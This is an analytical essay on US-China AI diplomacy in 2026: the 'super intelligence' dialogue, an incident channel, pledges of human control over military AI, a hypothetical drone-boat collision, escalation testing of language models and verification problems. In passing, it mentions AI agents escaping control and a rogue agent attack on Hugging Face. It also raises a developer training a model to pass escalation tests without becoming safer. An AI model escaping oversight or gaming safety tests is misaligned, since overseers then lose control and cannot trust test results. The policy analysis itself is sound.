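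Later that week, Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement in Washington. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), they agreed to create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Both governments confirmed the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

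Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing has mostly kept to "AI". In a Xinhua account of the November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi refers to "AI" and Trump to "SI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the difference may not matter. But many people understand superintelligence as software more capable than any human, and an official who wanted to avoid reporting a drone crash could argue that the drone's steering program was not superintelligence.

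The bigger problem is that different officials handle AI and crises at sea. In 2024 the White House, the State Department and China's foreign ministry led the AI talks. In 2026 the Treasury and China's trade negotiators took over, while defence officials discussed crises at sea separately. An accident with a military drone would concern both groups, and each might leave it to the other.

### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

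On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said in a speech that the meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had gone further. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

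The first promise would require a person to take part whenever an armed drone boat was about to fire. The second would allow an admiral to approve the launch of a thousand boats and let their software choose the targets, as American plans for the Taiwan Strait might require if the PLA jammed the boats' links. "Involved" also sets a low standard, since a soldier who approves 80 targets an hour is involved in every one of those decisions.

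Neither promise appears in the Chinese readout. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but the report does not mention military decisions. Washington does not appear to have published its own readout. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), released that day, promotes a Fox News interview that Trump gave in Shenzhen. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the commitment would work nine days after the meeting.

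Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately, since readouts leave a lot out and Xi's general phrase could include military AI. China's defence ministry had also taken a similar position in public. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reported that the ministry's spokesman said in March that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so the statement was partly a criticism of Washington. But until both governments publish the same wording, officers on either side have no agreed wording to apply.

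It is also unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. After the New York talks, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 (*貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen, but there seems to be no public account of a separate session. A caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese news site Caixin on 24 November, still described the next round as set for November. Officials may have met quietly, counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, or missed the deadline. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

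### What counts as an incident?

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US and Chinese governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz had pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report.

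Bessent's examples suggest he was thinking mainly of civilian AI. He told CNBC he wanted common protocols for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that escape control and for non-state groups that misuse AI. He also mentioned a rogue attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and held OpenAI's managers responsible for it. Neither government has publicly said whether the channel covers military systems.

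Even a civilian incident would be awkward to report without clear rules. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into the computers of an American port at a tense moment, Beijing might not know for several hours whether the agent had malfunctioned, a criminal had hijacked it or a Chinese intelligence unit had sent it. Warning Washington immediately could look like an admission of responsibility, but if Beijing waited until the next day, it might be too late to stop Washington from treating the intrusion as preparation for war. A rule requiring each side to report such incidents before it can explain them would make an early warning less incriminating.

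Some experts had modest hopes for the channel. Before the September talks, Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring AI safety incidents would be an important starting point.

### REAIM, the Political Declaration and the UN

Neither country has shown much enthusiasm for wider agreements on military AI. Both endorsed the statement from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the second summit's in 2024. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, both declined to join the declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The head of the Chinese delegation instead set out Beijing's own concept of "human-centered" military AI.

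In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Sixty countries have endorsed its voluntary norms, but China has not.

At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, American diplomats have resisted a new treaty and argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient. Chinese diplomats have supported a ban in principle, but only on a narrow class of weapons that nobody could stop once launched, which few armed forces would want. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, conceded that a global convention was unrealistic in the current climate, the South China Morning Post reported. He also said that countries broadly agreed on keeping human control over the use of force. Countries disagree about what such control requires.

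### An Autonomous Incidents Agreement

The most practical proposal for encounters at sea is an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Soviet-American naval agreement of 1972. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, suggests it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Governments would notify each other about the autonomous systems they had deployed and share information that could keep an accident from escalating. Washington and Beijing could build on their existing maritime talks.

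Horowitz acknowledges that the proposed agreement would always leave some uncertainty about how much autonomy a system has, and he expects it to work best in peacetime. He thinks the 1972 agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, a more cautious assessment than Sean Lynn-Jones's.

He is most worried about disclosure. If the US Navy explained how it keeps its drone boats from misidentifying ships, the PLA could use the information to make its own boats more reliable, and so more effective in a war. American officials who fear China will overtake the US in AI may prefer to say nothing. But the US Navy would also benefit if Chinese boats made fewer mistakes near its ships. The case for sharing is probably strongest for methods of avoiding collisions and weakest for methods of recognising targets.

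### One collision, two procedures

Suppose that at two in the morning a Chinese uncrewed boat rams an American coast guard patrol ship in the South China Sea and injures three sailors. A faulty software update caused the boat to misjudge the ship's speed, but nobody knows this yet. Four more boats of the same type are ten nautical miles away.

Under the September arrangement, the PLA unit that operates the boat would report the loss to its theatre command, which would inform the Central Military Commission. The commission would then decide whether to tell the civilian officials who run the AI channel. If those officials decided that a steering error was an AI incident, they could alert their American counterparts, perhaps at the Treasury. The Americans would call the Pentagon, which would contact the ship. If each of these six steps took 20 minutes, the message would reach the captain two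 hours after the collision, while the other four boats, at 30 knots, could reach the ship in 20 minutes.

The real procedure may be shorter, since the governments have not said who will staff the channel. The channel would still be better suited to a later stage of the incident. If Chinese engineers found that a hacker had altered the software, or that the fault lay in a commercial model that other companies also used, a warning through the channel would let American users check their own systems.

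An Autonomous Incidents Agreement has no official text, but one based on the 1972 rules might require the PLA, before the collision, to announce that its uncrewed boats were patrolling the area, describe the lights or radio signals that identified them, and name a duty officer for other ships to call. After the collision, the captain would radio that officer, who would reply with an agreed message confirming that the boat was Chinese, stating that nobody had ordered the collision, and promising that the other four boats were stopping.

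| Stage | September 2026 channel | Autonomous Incidents Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before the collision | No known duty to share anything | PLA tells the US side where its boats patrol and how to recognise them |
| First minutes | Patrol ship has nobody to call | Captain radios a Chinese duty officer, who stops the other boats |
| First hours | Civilian officials may alert each other, if they consider it an AI incident | PLA sends known facts through its naval attaché |
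| Following months | Experts may discuss the software fault | Naval officers examine the case at a regular review |

The promise to stop the boats would be the most useful part of the message. Suppose the captain thinks there is a 20% chance that the ramming was deliberate. If the PLA would apologise for a software fault every time after an accident and 90% of the time after an attack, an apology lowers the captain's estimate only to about 18%. Seeing all four boats stop would lower it from 20% to about 3%, if they would stop 90% of the time after an accident but only 10% of the time after a deliberate attack.

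Those numbers are invented, and if the PLA wanted to ram only one ship, it could stop the other boats too. Regular reviews would make that trick harder to repeat, because one software fault is believable but five in the same year, each close to an American ship, are not.

The arrangement would also fail if the duty officer were not allowed to speak. A Chinese officer who feared an investigation might wait for permission before confirming even that the boat was Chinese. An agreed script would help, because he would be under orders to read it. The arrangement would also need to cover coast guards, which the existing code for encounters at sea does not.

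### Common tests for escalation

CSIS wants both governments to test whether their language models tend to escalate crises. If they did this jointly, American and Chinese experts could agree on a set of fictional crises, and each government would put the same questions to the systems its officers use. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods could give officials a chance to discuss this, although he was talking about advanced models in general.

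The test would need many tries to find rare but dangerous advice. If a model recommends using nuclear weapons in 2% of its answers, there is a 36% chance that it will never do so in 50 independent tries. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer, testers would need about 150 tries. For a model that does so once in 1,000 answers, they would need about 3,000. They would also have to repeat the test after each update to the model.

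A developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass the test without making it safer in a real crisis. Each government would also be reluctant to show its results to the other, because a high rate of escalation would be embarrassing and a low one might lead a rival to think that pressure would work. Neither military is likely to let foreigners test a model that contains its plans.

Governments could avoid some of these problems by sharing test methods instead of results. Each could run the tests in private and fix what it found. Washington would not learn whether Chinese models were safe, but Chinese officers would be more likely to notice unsafe ones. Horowitz similarly recommends sharing technology that improves safety without improving military capability. He compares it to the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but says it is not yet clear how this would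 work for AI.

### Limits on AI in nuclear command

A stronger version of the Lima statement would ban specific uses of AI. Horowitz suggests that governments could promise to keep a human in the loop for every nuclear launch, which would rule out automatic triggers like the one the Soviet Perimeter system may have contained. Governments could still use AI to search for incoming missiles. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international panel of experts, has gone further by proposing legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command. Before the Beijing summit, CNAS recommended that Trump reaffirm the Lima statement and move discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts.

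A pledge not to automate nuclear launch is most needed from governments that fear a first strike could kill their leaders. These governments have the least reason to sign, because an automatic trigger would let them retaliate even if their leaders were dead. China may be becoming easier to persuade as its arsenal grows. But a pledge that covers only the launch itself would leave out warning systems, which are probably the more likely source of error.

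Horowitz mentions human involvement in early warning as another possible subject for agreement. For example, each government could promise that an officer would compare readings from two independent sensors before telling its leader that an attack was under way. If the comparison took two minutes, a Chinese leader with 16 minutes to decide would have 14 left, while a leader with only one minute would have no time for it.

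### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Unofficial talks have lasted longer than official ones. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have brought American and Chinese experts together to discuss AI and national security. This is a Track II dialogue, so the participants do not speak for their governments. Xiao, who describes American export controls as a source of Chinese mistrust, is one of the Chinese participants.

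The two teams found they needed to explain their vocabulary, so each wrote a glossary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) first appeared in August 2024, and the teams added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Readers can compare the American and Chinese definitions, but the teams have not merged them, and there was no agreed version as of October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). The Chinese experts had begun to define "meaningful human control", but the American list did not include the term.

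The gap affects what Bessent's promise would mean. American military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who chose where and when to launch a drone boat could arguably meet that standard even if the boat picked its own targets. But if control requires the ability to stop a weapon at any time, the same boat would be uncontrolled as soon as it lost its radio link. Both governments could therefore promise human control in good faith and later accuse each other of breaking the promise.

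The dialogue has since turned to this problem. *Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, 2026), written by an American and a Chinese author and published in the same month as the Washington summit, discusses steps that the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Such papers are not binding, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials use them. Their main value may be to give negotiators wording that experts from both countries have already debated.

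### The problem of verification

Cold War arms control relied heavily on things each side could count by satellite, such as missile silos and bombers. A silo takes months to build, but a technician can change how much autonomy a drone boat has in seconds, without changing how the boat looks. Even if Washington let Chinese inspectors read the boat's code, they would not know whether it was still running that code the next day.

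Human involvement is just as hard to check. Records could show afterwards whether an officer had approved a shot, but the government that kept them could also alter them. As a partial remedy, each boat could regularly transmit a digital fingerprint of its records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited them. This could show that nobody had changed the records after the incident, but not that they were complete or accurate to begin with. Jamming could also interrupt the transmissions.

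A government could therefore promise to keep its weapons under human control, secretly build ones that act alone, and gain an advantage if its rival kept the same promise. The risk of such deception is greatest for agreements that restrict what a side may build or use. It is smaller for a notice that drone boats will be patrolling an area, because the other navy can go and look.

### The case for imperfect agreements

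Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that critics should judge the September arrangement as a set of confidence-building measures rather than as arms control. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), published two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, she acknowledges that the dialogue and channel have no means of verification or enforcement, and that they do not restrain innovation or change the balance of power in AI.

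She thinks the two governments share enough interests to make this worthwhile. Both worry about how AI could affect decisions on nuclear weapons, and a 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". But she expects difficulties that Cold War negotiators did not have, because of the present rivalry and the nature of AI. Beijing, for instance, also sees AI as a possible threat to the Party's rule.

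Her distinction helps to answer the complaint that the talks are a way to buy time. American sceptics can point to Bessent's remark that Beijing wants guardrails because it is behind. Chinese sceptics can point out that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But neither side has to slow down while the talks continue, so a government would gain little by stalling. The complaint would be more serious if one side paused a weapons programme in return for talks.

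The lack of verification also matters less for an incident channel than for a ban. A captain who hears that four boats are stopping can watch them, and an engineer who hears about a software fault can look for it in his own systems. A harder problem for Lonergan's case is that Beijing might close the channel in a crisis, as it has suspended military talks before to show displeasure. Because the AI channel is part of the trade talks, it might be protected from a dispute over Taiwan but could be vulnerable to one over tariffs or chips.

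An imperfect agreement can also do harm if people believe it too readily. Suppose Beijing accepted that a human was involved in every American use of force. If a faulty American drone boat then fired on a Chinese frigate, Chinese leaders would have reason to conclude that an officer had ordered the attack, and Washington could not blame the software without admitting that it had broken its promise. A pledge of human control makes an unauthorised attack less likely, but it is safer with an agreed procedure for reporting failures, which gives the other side a reason to believe that such an attack was unauthorised.
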